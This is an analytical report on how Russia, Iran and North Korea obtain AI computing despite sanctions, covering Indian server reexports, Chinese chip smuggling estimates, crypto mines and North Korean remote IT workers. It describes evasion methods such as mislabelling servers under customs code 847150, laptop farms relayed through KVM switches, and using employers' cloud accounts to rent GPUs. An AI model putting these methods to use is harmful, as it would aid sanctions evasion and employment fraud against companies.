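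Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported the servers. Main Chain had registered only in January 2023, and its director had run a tourism agency and a tour operator. Shreya's founder started the company in Moscow in 1995, and by 2022–23 it owed about 85% of its 7.6 billion rupees of debt to Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank that finances the defence industry. Shreya's first recorded computer shipment to Russia, in September 2022, was worth about $755,000.

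The exports were legal in India, which has not joined the US and EU sanctions. On 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg's story, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain (which it spells "Mein Chein"). OFAC (2024) still allows trade in medicines with Shreya. According to the Deccan Herald, a US official said the sanctions signalled further action against Indian companies if talks with India brought no progress.

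The route had probably closed by then. Indian exports of one group of listed electronics to Russia collapsed in September 2024, just after the last shipments that Bloomberg found. But Bloomberg's data end in August, so they don't show whether the shipments continued.

### More chips than T1 counted

The XE9680 holds eight GPUs, so the servers with known specifications would contain:

998 × 8 = 7,984 H100s

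This is 1.4 times T1's March 2026 count of about 5,700 H100-equivalents for all of Russia. If the other 113 servers were also full of comparable chips, the total would be almost 8,900. The average price was $260,000 a server, or $32,500 for each chip with its share of the machine. That is about what one would expect for a server with eight H100s, and it would be high for a half-empty one.

OFAC valued Shreya's technology shipments since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars", far less than the $300 million Bloomberg reported for five months. Even $99 million would buy only about 380 servers at the average price, or roughly 3,000 H100s. OFAC may have counted only the shipments it could tie to particular Russian companies, and Bloomberg's data may contain duplicate records. Bloomberg's figure seems more reliable because it is based on individual servers and their specifications, while OFAC did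 not explain how it reached its figure.

Even if Bloomberg is right, there are several ways to reconcile its figure with T1's:

- T1 may have missed the servers, if the buyers kept them out of the spending reports that it used.
- T1 expressed its total in A100s, but if it treated an H100 as roughly equal to an A100, the 7,984 chips would fit easily within its 18,000.
- The importers may have sold some servers outside Russia. Chinese buyers were paying high prices for H100s in 2024, though Bloomberg did not trace the servers beyond the two importers.

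T1 most likely missed the servers, because the buyers had good reason to avoid attention. If so, the lower estimate of 5,000 H100-equivalents for Russia is too low. Yandex's three supercomputers and the Indian shipments together come to over 9,000, without counting Sber's machines or any other imports.

The shipments also weaken the evidence from trade statistics that Russia imported far fewer AI chips in 2024 than before the war. Customs officers recorded the Dell servers under the code for computers, 847150, so a search limited to the codes for chips would miss the H100s inside them.

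Nobody has publicly said where the servers are. Together they would need about 12 megawatts, a quarter of the grid connection that Yandex's Kaluga data center had in October 2024. The number of GPUs in them is close to the 9,000 that an anonymous expert attributed to Sber, but no public evidence connects the servers to the bank.

### The black market in China

Smugglers bring AI chips into China on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

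Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists detect 25% of the trade, so each chip in the reduced total represents four. This approach gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

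For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year each. It then added chips that buyers obtain without a middleman and got a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values from each range and averaged the results, giving more weight to the diversion cases.

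The two methods give similar results, but the evidence behind them is weaker than this agreement suggests. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of cases, and no court has established the quantity in either. The detection rate is an informed guess based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk are in the same range, but Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk based its figure on the CNAS estimate. Still, the alleged cases are so large that the total is very probably in the hundreds of thousands.

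Only a small part of this trade is visible in documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the average price in the government records, about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would contain around 450 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments would amount to less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

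In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found a record of a more advanced system in loan filings, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese company had offered a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. This rack has 72 chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. The filings placed it in a Shanghai data center, and a public warranty database listed its serial number as belonging to a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Another company at the site had described a smaller Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s.

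Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle, since they can weigh over 1,500 kilograms. The filings are good evidence against this claim, because a borrower who invents collateral risks prosecution for fraud. However, they document only one rack. At 16-bit precision, that rack would have the computing power of about 180 H100s, more than the high estimate for Iran's national AI platform before the April 2026 airstrike.

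Customs records for the second company also show how a false description can hide computing hardware. In May 2025 the company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". The shipment had the product code for computing servers, 847150, and a unit price of about $264,000, which is far too high for a chassis and almost exactly the price of Shreya's servers.

### Why the flows to Russia and Iran are harder to estimate

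Epoch AI's method needs many known cases, and there are too few public ones for Russia or Iran. If the 8,000 H100s from India were treated as the only detected shipment to Russia, Epoch AI's detection rates would imply 10,000 smuggled H100s at a rate of 80% and 80,000 at a rate of 10%. The higher figure would have cost at least $2.6 billion, several times the largest estimate of what Russian buyers spent on AI servers in 2025, so the calculation adds little to the spending figures.

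Cases are scarce partly because of what investigators look for. David Rybicki, an export-control lawyer, told Gerut that "the top priority for enforcement is anything with a China nexus". Investigations often take years, so a case over chips that reached Russia or Iran in 2026 might not become public until the end of the decade. Some sales will never lead to a court case, because the seller's country permits them. Bloomberg could trace Shreya's exports only because commercial firms collect shipping records from India.

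China's black market makes the problem worse. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so a broker there can sell to a Chinese company that is secretly buying for someone in Moscow or Tehran. Epoch AI would count those chips as smuggled to China. If 1% of its median estimate went on to Russia, Russia would gain 6,600 H100-equivalents, more than T1's national count. If 0.1% went on to Iran, the 660 H100-equivalents would be enough to put Iran near the top of its estimated range. Flows of this size would not show up in the Chinese figure, which is uncertain by over a million H100-equivalents.

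China's legal supply has also grown. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s there. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into chip smuggling to China, on the same day. By May 2026 the US government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. It is unclear how many arrived, but a broker could divert those that did to Russia or Iran without having to smuggle them into China first.

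Iran's purchases of AI chips are probably too small to pick out from ordinary trade. Customs data would record a server like the one Amirkabir University may have bought as one computer, if at all. Budgets and published chip counts are better evidence of how many chips Iran has than attempts to count shipments.

### Chinese accelerators as a substitute

Russian companies can also buy Chinese-made accelerators. Sber already uses some, and its former subsidiary Cloud.ru said in April 2026 that it was testing Russian and Chinese servers for a new data center near Moscow. www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026) puts the planned investment at about 30 billion rubles, enough for at most 7,500 H100-equivalents at the price assumed earlier for Russia. Neither company has published how many Chinese chips it has.

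The main drawback of these chips is their software. Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA platform to write code for its GPUs since 2007, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a different platform called CANN. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models, can run on Ascend chips through an adapter, but developers must rewrite any code written specifically for CUDA. They also have fewer experienced engineers and public examples to turn to when something fails.

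The cost is highest for training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Take 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each rated at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and suppose that poorer software lets them run at only 25% of that speed. A well-run H100 cluster achieves about 40%:

(1,000 × 780 × 0.25) ÷ (989 × 0.40) ≈ 490 H100s

The training run that would take 1,000 H100s about 184 days would take these chips just over a year. The 25% figure is an assumption, and a skilled team might do better.

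Running an existing model is easier. Versions of several Chinese open-weight models already run on Ascend chips, and the 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100. Two 910Cs could hold the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier with ample memory left over. For a Russian ministry or bank that mainly wants to run a chatbot, Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's with a moderate amount of engineering work.

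Supply is a bigger obstacle. Chinese companies pay black-market prices for Nvidia chips, which suggests they can't get enough good domestic ones. Russian buyers must compete with them. In November 2025, T1 expected limited availability of accelerators to continue holding back Russia's IT market in 2026, according to TASS's *Russia's IT market may grow 10% in 2026*. US pressure deters Huawei less than it deters most suppliers, because Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019.

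### The US measures of November 2026

The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to Southeast Asia in November 2026, mainly to stop diversion to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule in effect from 19 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts certain US-related companies. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies.

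The rule also restricts data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which the US government calculates by multiplying a chip's computing rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 at 16 bits:

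12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

That is close to the upper estimate for all of Iran, so the rule would not affect a data center that rented an Iranian company a few hundred H100s. Older US sanctions would still prohibit many such deals.

On 23 November the US Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliated companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the ban would have little effect because the department left out a provision that extends such bans to foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The department rejected his argument, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports the department's position on advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. Nvidia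 had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

The country rules may have a larger effect. Ko writes in *Jensen Huang scandal shakes Southeast Asia's data centers* that Nvidia has reportedly suspended server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the suspension lasts, brokers who supply Russia or Iran from these countries will have fewer new chips to buy and will probably pay more for them.

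The new licence requirements would probably not have stopped the Indian shipments, however. The Malaysian servers came from Dell, an American company that could qualify for the exception, and India is not among the countries to which exports now need a licence. The re-export to Russia already broke US rules, but the United States sanctioned Shreya only after the servers had left.

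## What do cryptocurrency mines in Iran and Russia show?

Some of the largest computing sites in Iran and Russia mine Bitcoin. One Iranian farm reportedly used 175 megawatts, over a hundred times what a thousand H100s would need. A Russian company used 533 megawatts in 2025, three years after the United States sanctioned it. Mining machines can't run AI, but the owners of these mines obtained power, buildings and many thousands of imported machines, so sanctions alone don't prevent a large computing project.

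### Mining shares and power use

Bitcoin miners earn coins by making guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Analysts measure mining by hashrate, the number of guesses a second.

The University of Cambridge made the best-known early estimates of each country's share of mining. It used data from some mining pools, in which miners combine their machines and split the rewards. The data showed the locations of the internet addresses that connected to the pools, and Cambridge assumed that the rest of the world's miners were distributed in the same way. Miners who disguised their location distorted the results. Cambridge put Russia's share at 11.23% in August 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), but Cambridge Judge Business School put it at 4.66% in January 2022. Some of that fall may reflect changes in the sample.

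More recent figures come from Luxor, a company that trades mining machines and provides services to miners. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts Russia's share of global hashrate at 17.2% for the third quarter of 2026, second only to the United States. Philpot doesn't explain how Luxor divides the total among countries. A Russian industry association estimates 13 to 17%, according to Realtid's *Kremls elräkning styr nu bitcoin*.

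Iran's share of global hashrate is now about 0.2%. Luxor estimates that the country's hashrate fell from roughly 9 to 2 billion billion guesses a second after the American and Israeli strikes of late February 2026, and attributes the drop to power grid damage. Internet shutdowns may have contributed, since a mine earns nothing when it can't connect to its mining pool.

Estimates of Iranian mining before the war vary widely. Luxor's figure implies a share of just under 1%, while VnEconomy's *Iran ước chiếm khoảng 2* cites estimates of 2 to 5%. MEXC's *Iran telah menjadi pusat penambangan cryptocurrency terbesar keempat di dunia* reports that Akbar Hasan Beklou, the head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company, said in November 2025 that Iran had 427,000 active machines using over 1,400 megawatts. Beklou and Luxor could both be right only if the machines used about 155 joules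 per trillion guesses, but even the Antminer S9, a common model from 2016, uses only about 100. Either Luxor missed much of Iran's mining or Beklou's figure is too high. Officials have a motive to exaggerate, because they can blame blackouts on illegal miners.

Beklou said that over 95% of the machines had no licence. If so, licensed mines used at most about 70 megawatts, although Iran had allotted them 600 in 2021. The government has had trouble finding the unlicensed machines, and in June 2026 it was offering rewards for tips (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). In December members of parliament amended a law to ban mining without official permission, according to the Russian news agency Prime.

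Russian utilities, with help from the police and mobile operators, search for illegal mines by their distinctive patterns of electricity use and internet requests. Vestnik Kavkaza reports that a deputy energy minister still put illegal mining in the North Caucasus, where mining is banned, at about 300 megawatts. If a government with access to electricity meters struggles to find mines, foreign analysts without that access could easily miss an AI cluster of the same size.

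Estimates of Russia's total mining power also vary. The energy ministry says mining uses 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Kommersant's *Потребление электроэнергии майнерами в России оценили в 2% от общего объема*. The System Operator, which manages the grid, counts mines and data centers together. Their combined capacity was 5,380 megawatts on 30 September 2026, up 1,055 since January, according to Kommersant's *Мощность ЦОД и объектов майнинга в России выросла в 2026 году* (2026). Subtracting the roughly 1 gigawatt of commercial data centers leaves about 4.4 gigawatts for mining. Subtracting instead the 1.7 gigawatts of "useful" data centers that a deputy minister cited in TASS's *Capacity of network-connected miners, data centers in Russia up by one third* leaves about 3.7. The highest estimate, more than 11 gigawatts, comes from a monitoring service run by the telecoms company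 MTS and is reported in ForkLog's *Russia's Mining Farms Surpass 11 GW in Capacity* (2025).

| Basis of the estimate | Mining power in Russia |
|---|---|
| Energy ministry's annual consumption | 1.8 GW on average |
| System Operator's total for the start of 2026, minus data centers | 2.6–3.3 GW |
| Luxor's hashrate, at 20 joules per trillion guesses | 3.2 GW |
| MTS, early 2025 | Over 11 GW |

Russian mining seems most likely to draw about 3 gigawatts. The ministry's figure fits Luxor's hashrate estimate only if almost every Russian miner has the newest machines, while 11 gigawatts of fairly modern machines would provide more than half of the world's hashrate.

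### The Chinese-Iranian farm at Rafsanjan

Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining in July 2019. The best-known mine that followed was in a special economic zone at Rafsanjan, in the south-eastern province of Kerman. Miners told CoinDesk that the mine's Chinese investor was a company called RHY. RHY's website had a video titled "175 MW Mine", which showed several hangars full of mining machines and a passing car with a Persian licence plate. The zone's website described the project as a joint Iranian-Chinese data center and did not mention mining. An analyst who relied on official descriptions would have mistaken the mine for a large data center.

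The identity of the Iranian partner is less certain. According to Iran International, a reporter for Iran's official news agency said that the Chinese company was working with "a military organization", which he did not name, and paying less for electricity than Iranian miners did. The Christian Science Monitor suggested in 2024 that the Revolutionary Guard might be involved in Iranian mining generally, because the United States and Israel had targeted Bitcoin wallets that they linked to it. Those links are weak evidence of who owned any particular mine.

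The farm stood next to high-voltage power lines. The same reporter said it had about 10,000 machines, too few to use the reported 175 megawatts. Even at 3.3 kilowatts each, typical of a large mining machine, they would have used only 33 megawatts. The 175-megawatt figure may describe the grid connection or the farm's planned size.

In January 2021, during severe blackouts, the state electricity company announced that the farm had temporarily closed (Yeni Şafak). Three months later the city's member of parliament said it would reopen, because Chinese investors had put in billions of tomans that "should not be lost" (IranWire). It is unclear whether the farm is still operating. The closure shows that even a licensed mine with foreign investors could lose its power when households ran short.

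### BitRiver

BitRiver, founded in 2017, became one of Russia's largest mining operators. It runs mining machines and rents space and power to other miners. One of its main sites is in Bratsk, a Siberian city with a large hydroelectric dam. *Cryptocurrencies and processing power in Russia*, a study of the surrounding Irkutsk region, attributes the growth of mining there to the region's geography, climate, economy and technical advantages.

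In April 2022 the United States sanctioned BitRiver's Swiss holding company and ten Russian subsidiaries, the first time it had sanctioned a cryptocurrency mining company. The U.S. Treasury (2022) argued that such companies help Russia earn money from its natural resources, and that they are vulnerable to sanctions because they rely on imported machines and ordinary currency.

BitRiver kept operating on a large scale. In 2025 it earned over $133 million and used 533 megawatts at 15 sites, according to DL News, which puts its fleet at more than 175,000 machines. Chinese companies such as Bitmain make most mining machines, so the machines are easier to import than Nvidia's AI chips.

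BitRiver's later collapse began with a dispute inside Russia. In 2023 a unit of the energy group En+ paid about $7.9 million in advance for Bitmain machines that BitRiver's parent, Fox Group, never delivered. In January 2026 a Russian court placed Fox Group under supervision in a bankruptcy case over the debt, as TheEnergyMag reports in *BitRiver Insolvency Looms as Bitcoin Miner Founder Placed Under House Arrest* (2026). The founder, Igor Runets, was also facing tax charges. DL News cited reports that BitRiver's machines were off and its staff had gone three months without pay. Kommersant reported that prosecutors later added a fraud charge over the undelivered machines and that Runets went to jail to await trial. Sanctions may have made it harder for Fox Group to get the machines, but no public evidence shows that they did.

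### What an AI operator could reuse

A Bitcoin mining machine can't run a neural network. It applies a function called SHA-256 twice to an 80-byte summary of the next batch of transactions. If the result is not below a target, it changes a number in the summary and tries again. This one calculation is built into the chips' circuits, so they can't be reprogrammed to do the multiplications and additions a neural network needs. They also have almost no memory to hold a network's billions of parameters, and no fast links to other chips. BitRiver's 175,000 machines therefore count as zero H100-equivalents.

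Graphics cards are an exception because they can run small AI models. Many miners used them for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, until it ended mining in September 2022. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these cards remain in Iran or Russia, and Bitcoin hashrate figures don't include them.

The most useful thing a mine could offer an AI operator is its power supply. If Rafsanjan really had 175 megawatts, it could have powered:

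175,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per H100 ≈ 117,000 H100s

With Epoch AI's more cautious assumptions about overhead, the figure would be about 86,000. Either number is far above the upper estimate for all of Iran, a thousand H100-equivalents, which would need only 1.5 megawatts. The upper estimate for Russia is 20,000, which would need about 30 megawatts, a small fraction of what BitRiver used. Both countries have much more electricity than their AI chips could use.

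Money is part of the reason. An Iranian buyer might pay $120,000 for an H100 with its share of a server, so 117,000 of them would cost about $14 billion, or over 120 times what Iran's National Development Fund set aside for AI. Mining machines cost a few thousand dollars each, so enough of them to use the same power would cost a few hundred million dollars at most.

An AI site also needs reliable power. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can switch off instantly when electricity is short, "something the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do". A mine that loses power for four hours loses the income from those hours. An AI cluster would need backup generators to keep a training run going, and a 175-megawatt site would burn about 190,000 litres of diesel in that time. Iran's grid could therefore rule out a site this large even if someone supplied the chips.

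The rest of a mine would need more work. The buildings and fans could remove the heat, but AI servers need cleaner air, and a large training cluster needs fast cables between its machines. A mine sends very little data over the internet, so serving many AI users might require new fiber. Electricians and technicians could keep their jobs, though few would know how to run an AI cluster. Brokers who import mining machines already have customs agents and ways to pay Chinese suppliers, but they would have to find someone willing to sell restricted chips.

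American companies show that these obstacles are manageable. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced over $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and several are selling bitcoins to pay for GPUs. Unlike Russian and Iranian miners, these companies can buy accelerators legally.

### Did Russia's crackdown free power for AI?

Russia legalised registered mining in 2024, then banned it in places short of electricity. According to BTC-ECHO's *Russland verbietet Bitcoin Mining bis 2032*, the bans cover ten regions until March 2031, along with southern Irkutsk and parts of Buryatia and Transbaikal. Since 15 August 2026 they have also covered Moscow, the surrounding region and part of the Kursk region. In March 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that would punish illegal mining by an organised group with up to five years in prison, Vedomosti reports.

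Aris (2026), in *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, writes that the crackdown on illegal mining freed 1.5 to 2 of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts that miners had been using in Siberia and the Far East, and that data centers are now getting this power. He gives no source for the numbers. They may come from the economist Dmitry Migunov, who, according to Rambler's summary, said in the newspaper Izvestia that restrictions on unofficial mining free as much as 2 gigawatts.

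The claim is probably several times too high. Nikolai Shulginov, who chairs the energy committee in Russia's lower house, said in January 2026 that a year of bans had freed only about 400 megawatts (Lenta.ru). This is consistent with the 320 megawatts that the governor of Irkutsk claimed for his region (The Moscow Times, *Irkutsk Bans Cryptocurrency Mining in Region's South Until 2031*, 2025). The starting figure of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for illegal mining is also doubtful, because it would account for nearly all Russian mining and leave little room for registered companies like BitRiver.

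Some power did become available. The System Operator said that lower consumption in areas with mining bans offset the growth from new mines and data centers in 2025, according to TASS's *Названа доля майнинга и ЦОД в энергопотреблении в России в 2025 году* (2025). But miners may since have started using some of that power again. CNews reports that MTS found 18% growth in the number of mining farms in Siberia and 27% in the Irkutsk region between 31 July and 30 September 2026. The number even grew by 11% in Moscow, where the new ban took effect about two weeks into that period. MTS didn't measure the farms' power use, so the new ones may be small.

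The state also can't simply give a miner's power to a data center. Irkutsk Segodnya (2025) reports that when a mine closes, its owner keeps the right to the grid connection, and that officials in Irkutsk were still working on a way to reassign it in April 2025. The officials wanted the power for public services, housing and factories.

There is no public evidence that any of the freed power now runs an AI cluster. Miner-world.ru, a website for miners, claims that former mines in Irkutsk and Krasnoyarsk are becoming data centers for machine learning, but it doesn't name any of them. The other projects it names are modest, such as a 440-rack site that Rostelecom plans to open in the Khabarovsk region in 2027. At the density of Yandex's Kaluga data center, that site would use about 7 megawatts, less than 2% of Shulginov's 400. www1.ru's *Russia can earn billions from data center services exports*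 lists other new data centers in the Far East but doesn't link them to former mines.

Anton Pyzhev, an economist who wants more data centers in Siberia, writes in *Развитие инфраструктуры данных в Восточной Сибири* (2026) that the sector is still growing slowly in Asian Russia and that investors prefer sites near Moscow and St Petersburg. The 200-megawatt center he proposes for Irkutsk is hypothetical and would take almost three years to open at half capacity. Putin has ordered the government to approve a programme of data centers in Kemerovo and Yakutia by the end of 2026, according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info.

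The Moscow ban could matter more for AI, because most of Russia's commercial data centers are there and have almost no room to grow. Realtid reports that, according to the energy ministry, mining was using about 1 gigawatt from the Moscow grid. A tenth of that could supply about 67,000 H100s, more than three times the upper estimate for the whole country.

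## What computing do North Korean workers and hackers use abroad?

Well over a thousand North Korean IT workers, most of them living in China, take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Some of these workers, and the country's hackers, use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on foreign AI chips. Some workers may also directly control GPUs that their employers rent, and they could rent GPUs themselves with borrowed identities.

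### How the IT worker scheme works

A North Korean worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities that helped North Koreans get jobs at 40 US companies. A US court sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), describes a cheaper way to fake an identity. The MSMT is the group of eleven governments that took over monitoring after Russia ended the UN panel. Members of a 15-person team living in the dormitory of a Chinese clothing factory put their own portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards they had found online. They often looked up the card's real owner on LinkedIn and copied that person's career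 history.

North Koreans pay other people to help them get hired, according to an FBI notice summarised in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). Freelancers from South Asia and West Africa send out as many applications as possible or do the interviews, and Americans appear on camera, give fingerprints and take drug tests.

The employer mails a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. The address belongs to a helper who, the FBI (2025) notes, may not know who the worker really is. The helper connects the laptop to the internet and often to a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch, which sends the laptop's video output to the worker and relays the worker's keystrokes and mouse movements back. To the laptop, the switch looks like an ordinary screen and keyboard, so the employer's security software may find nothing unusual. The employer also sees an American home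 internet connection. A house or office where a helper keeps such laptops running is called a laptop farm.

The salary goes to an account that the worker or a helper controls, often in the name of a shell company. Most of the money then goes to North Korea. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) puts the government's share at 85 to 90%. This fits the MSMT's finding that workers may keep as little as 5 to 10%.

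According to the FBI notice, some North Korean workers increasingly hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do their assignments for a fraction of the salary.

### The main US cases

In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for her part in a North Korean IT worker scheme that earned over $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She kept more than 90 laptops and shipped another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* reports that the workers she helped used 68 stolen identities.

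A few weeks earlier, the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. FBI agents searched 21 of them between 10 and 17 June 2025 and seized about 137 laptops. The other eight were probably the sites agents had searched in October 2024 while investigating Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two New Jersey men. In April 2026 the two men received sentences of 108 and 92 months. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together hosted hundreds of computers.

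In September 2026, FBI agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. In October, prosecutors announced an indictment in Ohio against two Americans and ten people based in China. The charges are still allegations, and prosecutors have not said whether the Ohio case is connected to the Texas searches.

| Case | US companies deceived | Revenue | Revenue per company |
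|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | $17 million | $55,000 |
| Wang and Wang | Over 100 | $5 million | $50,000 or less |
| Ohio indictment | About 70 | $3 million | $43,000 |

At a salary of $120,000, these amounts would be four to six months' pay, so the average worker probably had access to each company's systems for about six months at most. Some jobs must have lasted much longer than others.

The prosecutions have not stopped the scheme. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025) counts more than 136 US victims in the cases announced in November 2025. According to Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, the security company CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI with the Texas operation, found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, but the number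 of searches and convictions makes its figure plausible.

### Where the workers are and what they earn

The MSMT estimates that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, and fewer than 100 in Laos and four African countries. It also reports some in Cambodia but gives no number. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. Workers abroad have more reliable internet access and can find helpers and banks more easily.

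In 2023, the UN panel estimated that there were 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad, many more than the MSMT counted. Part of the difference may reflect a real decline, because China has sent groups of workers home and North Korea has made it easier to do the work domestically. The MSMT also calls its count conservative.

For 2024, the MSMT puts the workers' revenue at $350 million to $800 million. This is hard to reconcile with its headcount. It reports average earnings of $10,000 a month for workers overseas and says that those at home may earn about the same. If there were 1,450 to 3,200 workers in total, they would have earned:

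1,450 × $120,000 ≈ $174 million

3,200 × $120,000 ≈ $384 million

Revenue of $800 million would take about 6,700 workers at that rate. Either the MSMT missed many workers or the true revenue is near the bottom of its range. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million, but this doesn't confirm the MSMT's upper figure, because the United States belongs to the team and may have supplied that figure. Both estimates depend on government information that outsiders can't check.

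The number of workers in Russia may have grown since. According to the MSMT, Russian companies had contracts in early 2025 for more than 40,000 North Korean labourers, and 350 to 1,800 IT workers could have arrived that year, many on student visas. One Vladivostok company agreed to take 25 IT workers for ten years at a minimum average salary of $1,200 a month. An employer that knowingly hires North Koreans could let them use its computers under their real names, although Russia's shortage of AI chips limits the computing power the employer could offer.

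### Use of commercial chatbots

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in February 2025 that North Koreans had used its tools to debug code, gather information on hacking tools and research cryptocurrency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) cites this report and adds that two hacking groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor, have obtained ChatGPT accounts. In 2025, TraderTraitor also acquired accounts with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

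North Korean IT workers use chatbots to get jobs. In November 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks found files that suspected North Korean hackers had left exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The files included CVs for invented people, self-introduction scripts, and prepared answers to common interview questions. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) says the people behind this campaign created their false identities with tools such as ChatGPT.

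OpenAI's evidence of what the users did is fairly strong, because the company can see what they typed. Its claim that the users were North Korean is harder for outsiders to check. The claim about DeepSeek comes from one unnamed government.

A worker in Dandong with a chatbot account can use a model far larger than the old graphics cards in North Korean laboratories could run. But the chatbot's provider controls the chips and can refuse requests, read the conversations and close the account. The user also can't run a different model on the same hardware. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which a user who lost access to its chatbot could still run on other machines.

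### Laptop farms, employers' accounts and rented servers

A laptop farm gives North Koreans access to company networks but almost no AI computing. Suppose that all 187 devices seized in Texas were laptops whose built-in graphics could each do 5 trillion operations a second:

187 × 5 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.9 H100s

Some of the devices were KVM switches, and the laptops were spread over more than 40 homes, so the useful figure is even lower.

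A North Korean worker can get access to cloud services and their accelerators through an employer's account. Many companies rent servers by the hour from cloud providers, and an engineer with the right permissions can start a GPU server with a few commands. The provider bills the employer, whose identity it has checked, but it has not checked the identity of the person using the account.

Some North Koreans have worked for companies where such permissions are likely. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, told the MSMT that AI was among the sectors the workers targeted in Europe. One project in Britain was an AI web application. In the Wang case, between January and April 2024, someone overseas used the laptop of a Californian defence contractor, which develops AI-powered equipment, and stole technical data covered by US arms export rules. The Justice Department's accounts describe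 stolen files and source code, but not the use of GPUs.

An employer might not notice a small job. If adapting an open-weight model takes a day on four old Titan Xps, it would take a little over an hour on one H100. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would add less than $4 to the employer's bill. At that rate, a training run on 1,000 H100s would cost $72,000 a day, which almost any company would question.

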